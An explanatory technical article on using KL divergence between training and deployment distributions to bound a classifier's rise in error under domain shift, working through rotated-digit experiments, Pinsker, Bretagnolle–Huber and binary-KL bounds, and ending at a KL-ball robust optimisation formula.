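# KL divergence between training and deployment distributions as a bound on error under domain shift, and the case for penalising it

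## Domain shift and how KL divergence measures it

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Models usually make more errors after such a shift, sometimes many more. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. The vendor, calibration and acquisition protocol all affect the images, so software trained on images from other scanners does badly on the new one until somebody pays radiologists to annotate a new set. Researchers in domain adaptation try to avoid that expense by adapting a model from the old data to the new. They often measure the difference between the two sets of data with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how one probability distribution differs from another, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced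 in 1951.

### Upright and rotated digits

Handwritten digits are convenient for testing domain shift because researchers can control its size by rotating the images. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *KL Guided Domain Adaptation*, split MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 digit images, into six groups and rotated them counterclockwise by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees. They trained an ordinary neural network on the upright group alone. It classified 97.5% of the digits correctly at 15 degrees, 84.1% at 30, 53.9% at 45 and 22.3% at 75, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

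The source domain, S, is the joint distribution of inputs and labels that the labelled training data come from. In this example, the data are upright images x paired with the correct digits y. The target domain, T, is the joint distribution of the data people use the model on, such as the same digits tilted by 75 degrees. Their densities are $p_S(x,y)$ and $p_T(x,y)$. Any stored set of images is only a sample from its domain.

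A loss scores a single prediction. The 0/1 loss charges 1 for a wrong digit and nothing for a right one. Training normally uses the log loss, $-\ln \hat p(y|x)$, where $\hat p(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct digit; it comes to 0.11 if that probability was 90% and to 2.30 if it was 10%. Unlike the 0/1 loss it changes smoothly as the model's weights change, so an optimiser can follow its slope. Risk is the expected loss of a model h over a whole domain:

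$$R_S(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\,[\ell(h(x),y)], \qquad R_T(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\,[\ell(h(x),y)].$$

With the 0/1 loss, risk is the error rate, so the estimated target risk at 75 degrees is about 0.78. The quantity of interest is the gap between target and source risk, $R_T(h)-R_S(h)$, which Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) call the adaptation error in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*.

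Ordinary learning theory does not bound this gap. Kouw and Loog point out that its standard guarantee rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average loss on a sample can differ from the risk on the distribution the sample came from. A million more upright digits would give a very precise estimate of the source risk but leave the risk on tilted digits unchanged.

### Labels on one side only

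In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner has labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, so "unsupervised" refers only to the target data. If a few thousand tilted digits were labelled, we could estimate the target risk by counting mistakes. Without labels, we can't compute the loss on a target image because the loss depends on the true digit.

In general, no number of unlabelled images can make up for this. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that even perfect knowledge of $p_S(x,y)$ and of the target input distribution $p_T(x)$ does not determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target. Determining it requires a further assumption that singles out one possible $p_T(y|x)$, the distribution of labels given inputs in the target.

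An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose the source has equal numbers of ones and sevens, and a classifier answers "seven" whenever an image has a bar at the top. Bars appear on 90% of the sevens and 30% of the ones, so 60% of source images have a bar and the classifier errs on 20% of them all. In the target, 84% of images have a bar. This could be because sevens now make up 90% of the digits, with each digit written as before, in which case the error rate falls to 12%. It could also be because bars have become more common while the chance that an image is a seven remains 75% with a bar and 12.5% without, in which case the error rate rises to 23%. The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so no number of them can show whether the error rate has risen or fallen.

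The remaining option is to assume something about how the domains are related and derive an upper bound on the target risk from that assumption. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, a 2023 survey and test of such bounds, notes that the most common assumption is impossible to verify statistically in this setting. That assumption is that the distribution of labels given inputs is the same in both domains.

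### What can change between the domains

The example in which sevens become more common is a label shift, meaning that the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label does not. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) describes a medical example, in which preventive work lowers the rate of an infection but the clinical behaviour that goes with a given diagnosis stays the same.

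Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels given inputs does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The night images differ in brightness and contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

The distribution of labels given inputs can also change, which much of the literature calls concept shift. Kouw and Loog cite a prognosis task with the classes "remission" and "complications", in which more conditions count as complications by the time of testing, so the correct label for a patient with the same measurements can change. They argue that adaptation is impossible in this case without labelled target data, because estimating $p(y|x)$ requires inputs and labels observed together. The same classification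 of shifts is still used for current large models, for instance in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), although a real deployment can combine several of them.

Rotating images of digits mostly produces covariate shift, since a tilted 3 is still a 3, but it can also change the labels given inputs. If an image is rotated by 180 degrees, a pattern of pixels that meant 9 in training can mean 6 in use. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) reports experiments on rotated digits with every 9 removed for this reason. Angles up to 75 degrees mostly avoid the problem.

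For every digit, the claim that labels given inputs are the same in both domains requires a source label distribution for the tilted image, which is undefined if images at that tilt never occur in the source. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the average of such a conditional probability over the target can then take any value. People can fill the gap with what they know about digits, but that knowledge is an extra assumption. The problem does not arise under overlap, the condition that everything that can occur in the target also has positive probability in the source. Nguyen and colleagues assume a stronger version, in which the two domains cover exactly the same inputs and labels.

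### The divergence

For two distributions over a finite or countable set of outcomes a, the KL divergence of the target from the source is

$$\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)=\sum_a p_T(a)\,\ln\frac{p_T(a)}{p_S(a)},$$

and for continuous distributions an integral over densities replaces the sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)=\int p_T(a)\,\ln\frac{p_T(a)}{p_S(a)}\,da.$$

The logarithm measures the evidence a single outcome gives for the target over the source, and the divergence is the average of that evidence over outcomes drawn from the target. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

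Take two coins. The source coin is fair and the target coin lands heads 90% of the time. Then

KL(T‖S) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

Exchanging the roles gives

KL(S‖T) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

The divergence is therefore asymmetric, so it is not strictly a distance. It also has no upper limit. If the target coin is fair and the source coin shows tails once in a million tosses, KL(T‖S) is about 6.2 nats, and it grows as tails become rarer in the source. If the source coin has two heads, the ratio for tails has a zero denominator and KL(T‖S) is infinite. The divergence in the opposite direction can still be small. If the target has two heads and the source is fair, KL(T‖S) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the source often produces heads, the target's only outcome.

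Upright digit images and those rotated by 75 degrees may have almost no pixel patterns in common. If the target puts probability on images that the source never produces, KL(T‖S) is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the error.

The usual names for the two directions of KL divergence are unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues call KL(T‖S) the reverse KL and KL(S‖T) the forward KL. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) calls KL(p‖q) forward when p is fixed and training adjusts q. *CPGD* (2025), on reinforcement learning for language models, follows the same rule, with the old version of the model as p and the new version as q. The rule doesn't determine which direction is forward in domain adaptation, because training can change both distributions at once. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) takes p as the actual distribution and q as an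 approximation to it. A reader who thinks of the target as the actual distribution and the training data as an approximation would call KL(T‖S) forward, the opposite of Nguyen and colleagues' usage. Whichever name is used, the average is taken over the distribution written before the bars.

Total variation is a second measure of difference, and the link from KL to error runs through it. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event:

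$$\mathrm{TV}(T,S)=\sup_A |T(A)-S(A)|=\tfrac12\int |p_T(a)-p_S(a)|\,da.$$

The total variation between the fair coin and the 90% coin is 0.4, the difference in their chance of heads. Total variation is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1, though some papers leave out the factor of one half, so their values run up to 2. For two bell curves of unit variance with means 1 apart, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats and the total variation is 0.38. With means 10 apart, the KL divergence is 50 nats, while the total variation is almost 1, its maximum.

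### Encoder and representation

In most image classifiers, an encoder maps the input x to a list of numbers z, the representation, and a classifier then predicts the label y from z. In the digit experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, the encoder is a small network of four convolutional layers followed by a pooling step. It is also probabilistic. For each image it outputs a mean and a variance for every feature, and the program draws z from the normal distribution with those means and variances. As the variances shrink to zero, this becomes an ordinary encoder.

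The same encoder processes both domains, producing one distribution of representations, $p_S(z)$, from the upright images and another, $p_T(z)$, from the tilted ones. How far apart these distributions are depends on the encoder. If its features are the angles of pen strokes relative to the edge of the page, an upright 7 and a tilted 7 get different representations, but if they depend only on the angles between strokes, the two sevens get similar ones. The random draw also helps the distributions overlap, since a normal distribution with positive variance has some density at every point.

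Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for a model with a bounded loss, a small KL(T‖S) between the joint distributions of representations and labels limits how far the target risk can rise above the source risk. They also recommend that training reduce the divergence between the two domains' representations while fitting the source labels. The theorem does not by itself justify this recommendation, because it concerns representations together with their labels, and the learner has no labels in the target domain.

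## Why a small divergence limits the rise in error

A model's risk is an average of its losses, weighted by how often each combination of input and label occurs. A change of domain leaves the loss on every combination as it was and changes only the weights. If the weights change little and no single loss is very large, the average cannot change much. Nguyen and colleagues turned this into an inequality, their Proposition 1. For a loss that always lies between 0 and M,

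$$R_T(h)\;\le\;R_S(h)+M\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)}.$$

The divergence here is between the joint distributions of inputs and labels. With the 0/1 loss, M is 1, so the error rate can rise by at most 10 percentage points when the divergence is 0.02 nats. The divergence does not depend on the model, so the same limit holds for every model whose loss stays within M.

### From changed weights to a divergence

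Write $\ell(x,y)$ for the loss of the model h on input x with label y. Both risks are integrals of this one function, so the gap is the loss integrated against the difference of the densities:

$$R_T(h)-R_S(h)=\int \ell(x,y)\,\big[p_T(x,y)-p_S(x,y)\big]\,dx\,dy.$$

The invented example of ones and sevens is small enough to follow through the whole proof. The classifier answers "seven" whenever an image has a bar, and in the version where its error rate rises from 20% to 23%, the four combinations have these probabilities:

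| Combination | Source | Target | Difference | 0/1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with a bar | 0.45 | 0.63 | +0.18 | 0 |
| One with a bar | 0.15 | 0.21 | +0.06 | 1 |
| Seven without a bar | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 1 |
| One without a bar | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.21 | 0 |

Multiplying each difference by its loss and adding up gives 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03, which is the gap.

Nguyen and colleagues keep only the region A where the target density is at least as large as the source density. The loss is never negative, so everything outside A can only pull the gap down, and leaving it out gives an upper limit. In the example this drops the −0.03 and leaves 0.06. They then replace the loss inside A with its largest possible value:

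$$R_T(h)-R_S(h)\;\le\;\int_A \ell\,(p_T-p_S)\;\le\;M\int_A (p_T-p_S)\;=\;M\cdot\mathrm{TV}(T,S).$$

In the example, this treats both rows with a bar as errors and gives 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.24. The final equality holds because A contains every combination that became more probable and none that became less probable, so no other event differs more in probability between the domains. A classifier with a loss of M everywhere in A and zero elsewhere would have a gap of exactly M times the total variation, so nobody can tighten this step without knowing more about the model.

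Pinsker's inequality then replaces total variation with KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(T,S)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)}.$$

The divergence in the example is 0.136 nats, so the inequality gives a bound of 0.26, slightly above the total variation of 0.24. Mark Pinsker proved a weaker version in 1960. Agrawal and Horel (2020), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, credit Kullback, Kemperman and Csiszár with independently strengthening it later that decade.

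The square root appears because, for small shifts, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in probability. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time differs from a fair coin by 0.01 in total variation and by 0.0002 nats in KL divergence, and the square root of half of 0.0002 is 0.01. The factor of one half therefore can't be any smaller. The square root also means that halving the permitted rise in error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter of its value.

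The inequality also gives the smallest divergence that could explain an observed rise in error. Nguyen and colleagues' ordinary network misclassified about 78% of digits tilted by 75 degrees. If it misclassified 2% of upright digits, its error rate rose by 0.76, which requires a divergence of at least 2 × 0.76², or about 1.16 nats.

Nguyen and colleagues state their result for representations z rather than inputs x, but the proof is the same apart from one extra step at the start. Their encoder draws z at random, and the model's prediction for an image is the average of the classifier's probabilities over many draws. Suppose one draw gives the correct digit a probability of 90% and another 10%. The averaged prediction is 50%, with a log loss of 0.69, whereas the two separate log losses average 1.20. Because log loss is a convex function of the probability, the loss of the average is never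 more than the average of the losses (Jensen's inequality). A limit on the average loss over draws therefore also limits the loss of the model's final prediction.

A learner without target labels cannot compute the joint divergence. In the other version of the ones and sevens example, where sevens become more common, KL(T‖S) is 0.368 nats instead of 0.136, although the unlabelled images are the same. The learner can use those images to estimate only the part of the divergence that comes from the inputs. The rest comes from the labels given the inputs.

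### A second derivation, without a maximum loss

Wang and Mao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, reach the same kind of limit by a different argument, which also covers some losses that have no maximum. They start from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which expresses KL divergence as the largest value that a certain expression can reach:

$$\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)=\sup_g\Big\{\mathbb{E}_T[g]-\ln \mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{g}\big]\Big\}.$$

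Here g is any bounded function that assigns a number to each pair of input and label. For every such g, the expression in braces is at most the divergence.

To see why, take the source distribution and multiply its density by $e^{g}$, which gives more weight to the pairs where g is large. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}_S[e^g]$ makes the total probability 1 again. Call the result Q. Writing out the logarithms gives

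$$\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)-\Big(\mathbb{E}_T[g]-\ln \mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{g}\big]\Big)=\mathrm{KL}(T\|Q),$$

and a KL divergence is never negative. The two sides of the formula meet when Q is the target itself, which happens when g is the log ratio of the target density to the source density. (If that ratio is unbounded, bounded functions can come as close as one likes.) The inequality also survives for an unbounded g as long as $\mathbb{E}_S[e^g]$ is finite, and this allows an unbounded loss.

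The loss enters through the choice of g. Let g be the loss multiplied by some number t. After moving the source risk out of the logarithm, the inequality becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)\;\ge\; t\,\big[R_T(h)-R_S(h)\big]-\ln \mathbb{E}_S\Big[e^{\,t(\ell-R_S(h))}\Big].$$

The first term on the right is proportional to the gap. The logarithm depends only on the source and is large if the loss varies widely there. If the logarithm is small, a large gap implies a large divergence.

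Wang and Mao assume for this purpose that the loss is subgaussian. A loss is R-subgaussian on the source if, for every number t, positive or negative,

$$\ln \mathbb{E}_S\Big[e^{\,t(\ell-R_S(h))}\Big]\le \frac{t^2R^2}{2}.$$

The R without a subscript is a measure of spread, not a risk. A normal distribution with standard deviation R satisfies the condition with equality, so roughly speaking a subgaussian loss produces extreme values no more often than a normal distribution does. Write Δ for the gap. The divergence is then at least $t\Delta-t^2R^2/2$, whatever the value of t. The best choice is $t=\Delta/R^2$, which makes the divergence at least $\Delta^2/(2R^2)$. Solving for the gap gives their Theorem 4.1:

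$$\big|R_T(h)-R_S(h)\big|\le\sqrt{2R^2\,\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)}.$$

The absolute value is there because t may be negative, so the argument works equally well when the risk falls.

For a bounded loss, this is the same limit as before because of Hoeffding's lemma, which Seldin (2025) proves in full in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. By the lemma, any random quantity between a and b is subgaussian with R = (b − a)/2. An exponential curve bends upwards, so between a and b it lies below the straight line joining its end points. Among quantities with a given mean, the expectation of the exponential is therefore largest for one that takes only the values a and b. Once the mean is subtracted from such a quantity, the logarithm in the definition is zero at t = 0 and has zero slope there. Its second derivative in t is at most (b − a)²/4, because p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4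 for a probability p. By a Taylor expansion, the logarithm is then at most t²(b − a)²/8, which is the subgaussian condition with the stated R.

A loss between 0 and M thus has R = M/2, and $\sqrt{2(M/2)^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ equals $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The same argument proves Pinsker's inequality, which the first derivation used. If we replace the loss with a function that is 1 on the region A and 0 elsewhere, the function's expectations in the two domains differ by exactly the total variation, and its range is 1, so R = 1/2. Agrawal and Horel describe Pinsker's inequality as the special case, for bounded functions, of a result that holds for all subgaussian functions.

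### Which losses qualify

Wang and Mao point out that their theorem, unlike that of Nguyen and colleagues, doesn't require the cross-entropy loss (another name for the log loss). It also limits the gap in both directions. These advantages matter less for bounded losses. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues uses only the fact that the log loss lies between 0 and M, so it works for any other loss in that range. If the proof keeps the region where the source density is larger, instead of A, it limits a fall in risk in the same way. For example, when sevens rise to 90% of the digits, the error rate falls from 20% to 12%. The divergence is 0.368 nats, which limits the change to at most 0.43 in either direction.

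A similar bound holds for some unbounded losses. Suppose a model forecasts temperature and its errors on the source are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The absolute error has no maximum, so the first derivation doesn't apply. But the absolute error is subgaussian with R = 2, so a divergence of 0.02 nats can change its average by at most 0.4 degrees.

Some common losses are not subgaussian. With the squared error of the same forecasts, very large values are so frequent that the expectation in the definition becomes infinite once t reaches 1/8. The log loss can also fail to be subgaussian. If the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label were spread evenly between 0 and 1, its log loss would follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the expectation would be infinite for any t of 1 or more.

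No proof can give such losses a limit that is proportional to the square root of the divergence and valid for every target. Agrawal and Horel show that such a limit exists only if the logarithm in the definition grows no faster than a multiple of t². Suppose the loss is exponentially distributed with an average of 1 on the source. Reweighting the source examples can produce a target in which the loss is still exponential but averages 10, at a divergence of 6.7 nats. Raising the average to 100 takes 94 nats. The gap between the target and source averages then grows elevenfold, from 9 to 99, while the square root of the divergence grows less than fourfold. As the target average rises further, the gap eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the square root.

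If a classifier's loss has a known maximum, the loss is subgaussian. Otherwise, labelled source data can give some indication of whether it is, but the condition concerns rare, very large losses, and a sample may contain none of them.

### Using the smaller of the two divergences

For bounded losses, either direction of KL divergence will do. Hoeffding's lemma depends only on the range of the loss, so a bounded loss is subgaussian on the target as well as on the source. Exchanging the domains in the second derivation therefore gives another valid limit, with KL(S‖T) in place of KL(T‖S). Wang and Mao combine the two in their Corollary 4.2:

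$$\big|R_T(h)-R_S(h)\big|\le M\sqrt{\tfrac12\min\{\mathrm{KL}(T\|S),\,\mathrm{KL}(S\|T)\}}.$$

The first derivation works with the KL divergence taken in either direction, because total variation is symmetric and Pinsker's inequality holds both ways. If sevens rise from 50% of the digits in training to 90% in deployment, the divergence of deployment from training is 0.368 nats, which limits the rise in error to 0.43. The reverse divergence is 0.511 nats, which gives a limit of 0.51, so the choice of direction matters little here.

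The order of the two distributions matters much more when the target contains something entirely new. Suppose a hospital keeps its old MRI scanners and adds one whose images look like nothing in the training data. If the new scanner produces 10% of all images and the rest are as before, KL(T‖S) is infinite. But KL(S‖T) is only −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, because everything in the source is still common in the target. The corollary then limits the rise in the error rate to 0.23. A finite limit makes sense here, since even a model that misread every new image could add at most 0.10 to its error rate. So the limit can still be useful when the domains don't fully overlap. But if each domain contains things that the other lacks, as upright and steeply tilted digits may, both divergences are infinite and swapping the distributions doesn't help.

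The corollary requires the loss to be bounded. If the loss is unbounded, exchanging the domains requires it to be subgaussian on the target, which a learner without target labels cannot check. In the hospital example, an unbounded loss could be arbitrarily large on images from the new scanner.

Wang and Mao also give a looser bound, $\tfrac{M}{2}$ times the square root of the sum of the two KL divergences. This sum, called Jeffreys' divergence, is symmetric, so we don't have to choose a direction, but it is infinite if either KL divergence is.

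### Keeping the log loss bounded

The error rate is at most 1, so M = 1, but the log loss has no maximum. Most classifiers end in a softmax, which turns the network's scores into positive probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of the correct label can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the log loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Nguyen and colleagues deal with this by giving every class a minimum probability of $e^{-M}$. For C classes with softmax outputs $p_1,\dots,p_C$, the adjusted probabilities are

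$$\tilde p_i = K\,p_i+e^{-M},\qquad K=1-C\,e^{-M}.$$

This amounts to mixing the classifier's output with a uniform guess. No label can have a probability below $e^{-M}$, so no loss can exceed M. In the paper's example, M is 3, so the minimum probability is about 0.05. With ten digits, K, the weight on the softmax output, is then about 0.5, and a softmax output of 0.9 becomes 0.50. As long as K is positive, the classes keep the same order of probability, so the model still picks the same digit and its error rate doesn't change.

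K is positive only if $C\,e^{-M}$ is less than 1, which means M must exceed ln C. A uniform guess over C classes has a log loss of exactly ln C, and any other prediction gives at least one class a probability below 1/C, so no classifier can have a maximum loss below ln C. For ten digits M must exceed 2.30, and for a thousand classes it must exceed 6.91. An M of 3 would be too small for Office-31, a set of images in 31 categories on which Nguyen and colleagues also tested their method. K would be −0.55, which would reverse the order of the classes and make some of the probabilities negative.

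Adjusting a model to keep its log loss below a low maximum, M, also raises the lowest loss it can achieve. With ten digits and M = 3, the model can give any digit a probability of at most 0.55, so its log loss is at least about 0.6 nats even when its prediction is correct. Raising M to 5 lowers this minimum to about 0.06 nats, but increases the permitted gap between source and target risk by two thirds at any given divergence. The inequality applies to the adjusted model, whose source risk includes the extra loss, and not to the original one.

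The bound can be tightened because Hoeffding's lemma depends on the range of the loss, not its maximum M. With M = 3, the loss on ten digits runs from 0.6 to 3, a range of 2.4. Replacing M with 2.4 lowers the bound by a fifth, so at a divergence of 0.02 nats the target log loss can exceed the source log loss by at most 0.24 nats instead of 0.30.

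## How tight the bound is

The bound on the rise in risk can be loose for two reasons. Its proof treats the model as having the maximum loss on everything that became more common, and it then replaces total variation with a function of the KL divergence. Two normal distributions with unit variance show how much the replacement can loosen the bound, since both quantities have exact formulas. If the means are a distance δ apart, the KL divergence is δ²/2 nats in either direction, and the total variation is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than u.

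| δ | KL (nats) | True total variation | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Best limit from KL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.197 | 0.250 | 0.343 | 0.248 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.500 | 0.627 | 0.486 |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.547 | 0.750 | 0.822 | 0.698 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.683 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.865 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.866 | 1.500 | 0.994 | 0.989 |

For small shifts of a normal distribution, Pinsker's bound on total variation is about 25% too high. At δ = 2, where the KL divergence is 2 nats, it is 46% too high and equals 1, the maximum possible total variation, so the inequality gives no information from 2 nats on. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, points out that at 2.01 nats Pinsker's inequality cannot even be used to show that the two distributions overlap. The bound on target error becomes uninformative sooner if the model already makes errors on the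 source. With a source error of 5%, it reaches 100% at about 1.8 nats.

### A limit that never reaches 1

In the late 1970s Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber proved an inequality that stays below 1 for every finite divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(T,S)\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)}}.$$

Canonne gives a short proof, adapted from a textbook by Alexandre Tsybakov. At each outcome, take the smaller of the two densities. These values integrate to 1 − TV, and the larger ones integrate to 1 + TV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two integrals is at least the square of the integral of $\sqrt{p_T\,p_S}$, so

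$$1-\mathrm{TV}^2\;\ge\;\Big(\int\!\sqrt{p_T\,p_S}\Big)^2=\Big(\mathbb{E}_T\big[e^{\frac12\ln(p_S/p_T)}\big]\Big)^2\;\ge\;e^{-\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)}.$$

The last step is Jensen's inequality, since the exponent averages −KL/2 over the target.

Wang and Mao bound the gap by M times the smaller of the Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber values. For small divergences, the Bretagnolle–Huber value is larger by a factor of √2. The two curves cross near 1.59 nats, where both equal 0.89, so the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality improves on Pinsker's only when the bound already allows the error rate to rise by 89 percentage points. For comparison, a classifier that guesses among ten digits is wrong 90% of the time. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is mainly useful for other problems, such as Canonne's example of finding how many tosses are needed to tell a fair coin from a slightly biased one. As the permitted chance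 of a mistake shrinks, the total variation between the two sequences of tosses has to approach 1, and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality can show how many more tosses this takes, while Pinsker's can't.

The last column of the table comes from *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound* (Koolen, 2020), which calculates the largest total variation that two distributions can have at a given KL divergence. We only need to consider distributions over two outcomes. If we take the event whose probability differs most between the domains and record only whether it happened, the total variation stays the same and the KL divergence can't increase. This leaves a minimisation over one variable, which has no simple formula but which a computer solves at once. At 0.5 nats, the worst case is an event with a probability of about 82% in the target and 33% in the source. Pinsker's bound there is only 3% above the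 best possible one, so below 0.5 nats a tighter inequality in KL alone would improve on it very little. Above 2 nats, the best possible bound is almost exactly 1 − e^(−KL), which corresponds to an event that is certain in the target and has probability e^(−KL) in the source.

### Many small shifts

KL divergence adds up over independent coordinates. Suppose an input has 1,000 independent normal coordinates with unit variance, and each mean shifts by 0.1. One coordinate contributes 0.005 nats, and someone who saw only that coordinate could guess the domain correctly 52% of the time. All 1,000 contribute 5 nats. The total variation is then 0.886, while the Bretagnolle–Huber bound on it is 0.997 and the Pinsker bound is 1.58. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) states both inequalities for n independent copies of a distribution, using n times the KL divergence.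 Pinsker's bound is already uninformative at 400 coordinates, where it reaches 1, the maximum possible total variation.

The total variation is large because the two domains are easy to tell apart with 1,000 coordinates. But a model need not depend on the differences between them. If the label depends only on the first coordinate, in the same way in both domains, and the model uses only that coordinate, the divergence that matters for its error is 0.005 nats and the error rate can rise by at most 4 percentage points. A divergence computed on whole inputs includes every difference between the domains, relevant or not. It is infinite if even one target image in a million is of a kind that never occurs in the source.

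### The log loss with ten classes

The limit on the log loss runs out earlier than the limit on the error rate. In the example that Nguyen and colleagues give, M is 3, and with ten classes the minimum probability keeps the log loss at about 0.6 or more. Even a classifier that is always right and fully confident on the source therefore has a bound of

$$0.6+3\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)}.$$

A uniform guess over ten classes has a log loss of 2.30. The bound passes that value when the divergence reaches about 0.65 nats, and beyond this point it allows a target loss worse than uniform guessing. At 1.29 nats it passes 3, the maximum possible loss.

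Changing M barely helps. The best M for ten classes is about 3.2, which raises the first threshold from 0.65 to 0.67 nats. Using the range of the loss instead of its maximum raises it to about 1.0 nats. The digits tilted by 75 degrees still exceed that threshold, because their error rate implied a divergence of at least 1.16 nats from the upright digits. A bound computed on the images themselves therefore could not have guaranteed a log loss better than guessing.

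### The best limit for an error rate

Pinsker's inequality ignores the source error. A rise from 5% to 25% and a rise from 40% to 60% are both changes of 0.2, but the first requires a much larger change in the distribution. To make use of this, treat "the model is wrong" as a single event, with probability $e_S$ in the source and $e_T$ in the target, and compute the KL divergence between these two probabilities alone:

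$$\mathrm{kl}(e_T\|e_S)=e_T\ln\frac{e_T}{e_S}+(1-e_T)\ln\frac{1-e_T}{1-e_S}.$$

The binary KL divergence between the target and source error rates, $\mathrm{kl}(e_T\|e_S)$, can't exceed KL(T‖S), because the full divergence is the sum of this binary divergence and two other non-negative terms. These are the divergence between the domains among the cases the model gets wrong, weighted by $e_T$, and the divergence among the cases it gets right, weighted by $1-e_T$. The largest target error that KL(T‖S) permits is therefore the largest $e_T$ that satisfies $\mathrm{kl}(e_T\|e_S)\le\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)$.

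No formula gives that value directly. But above $e_S$ the binary divergence only increases with $e_T$, so we can find it by repeatedly halving an interval, the method that Seldin recommends for the corresponding problem in learning theory. For a source error of 5%, the results are:

| KL(T‖S) in nats | Largest target error, binary KL | Largest target error, Pinsker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.4% | 12.1% |
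| 0.1 | 17.3% | 27.4% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 82.1% | over 100% |

With only the source error and the divergence to go on, nobody can improve on the middle column. At 0.1 nats, a target in which every mistake is 3.46 times as common as before and every correct answer 0.87 times as common has a divergence of exactly 0.1 and an error rate of 17.3%. The limit reaches 100% only when the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. If the source error were exactly zero, any finite KL(T‖S) would force the target error to be zero as well, whereas Pinsker's inequality would still permit a rise. (This requires a true source error of zero. Finding no mistakes in a sample is not enough.)

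The same reasoning raises the minimum divergence that an observed failure implies. If the error rate rises from 2% on upright digits to 78% on digits rotated by 75 degrees, the divergence must be at least 2.5 nats, more than double the 1.16 nats that Pinsker's inequality gives.

The binary KL bound also holds with the domains exchanged, so $\mathrm{kl}(e_S\|e_T)$ is at most KL(S‖T). For the hospital whose new scanner produces 10% of its images, Pinsker's inequality allowed error to rise by up to 0.23. If the model makes no errors on images from the old scanners, the exchanged binary bound limits target error to 10%, exactly the new scanner's share of images. The two versions generally give different limits. With 5% source error and a divergence of 0.1 nats, the exchanged version limits target error to 20.6% instead of 17.3%.

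Even the best limit can be far above the actual error rate, because KL divergence measures how much the distribution has changed, not whether inputs the model gets wrong have become more common. In the version of the ones and sevens example where bars become more common, the divergence is 0.136 nats and the binary limit on the target error is 43%, but the error rate only rises from 20% to 23%. Only 0.003 of the 0.136 nats comes from the change in how often the classifier is wrong. The rest comes from changes in the mix of images among its right answers and among its wrong ones. In the version where sevens become more common, the limit is 59% and the error rate falls to 12%.

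### The worst case over a KL ball

Operations researchers arrived at the same quantity from a different problem. In distributionally robust optimisation, a planner who doesn't trust an estimated distribution chooses the decision that does best under the worst distribution near it. "Near" often means within a KL ball, the set of all distributions whose divergence from the estimate is at most some η. With the source at the centre, the worst expected loss in the ball is the highest target risk that a divergence of η allows. The usual primary source for its dual form is Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*:

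$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)\le\eta}R_T(h)=\inf_{\alpha>0}\Big\{\alpha\ln\mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{\ell/\alpha}\big]+\alpha\eta\Big\}.$$

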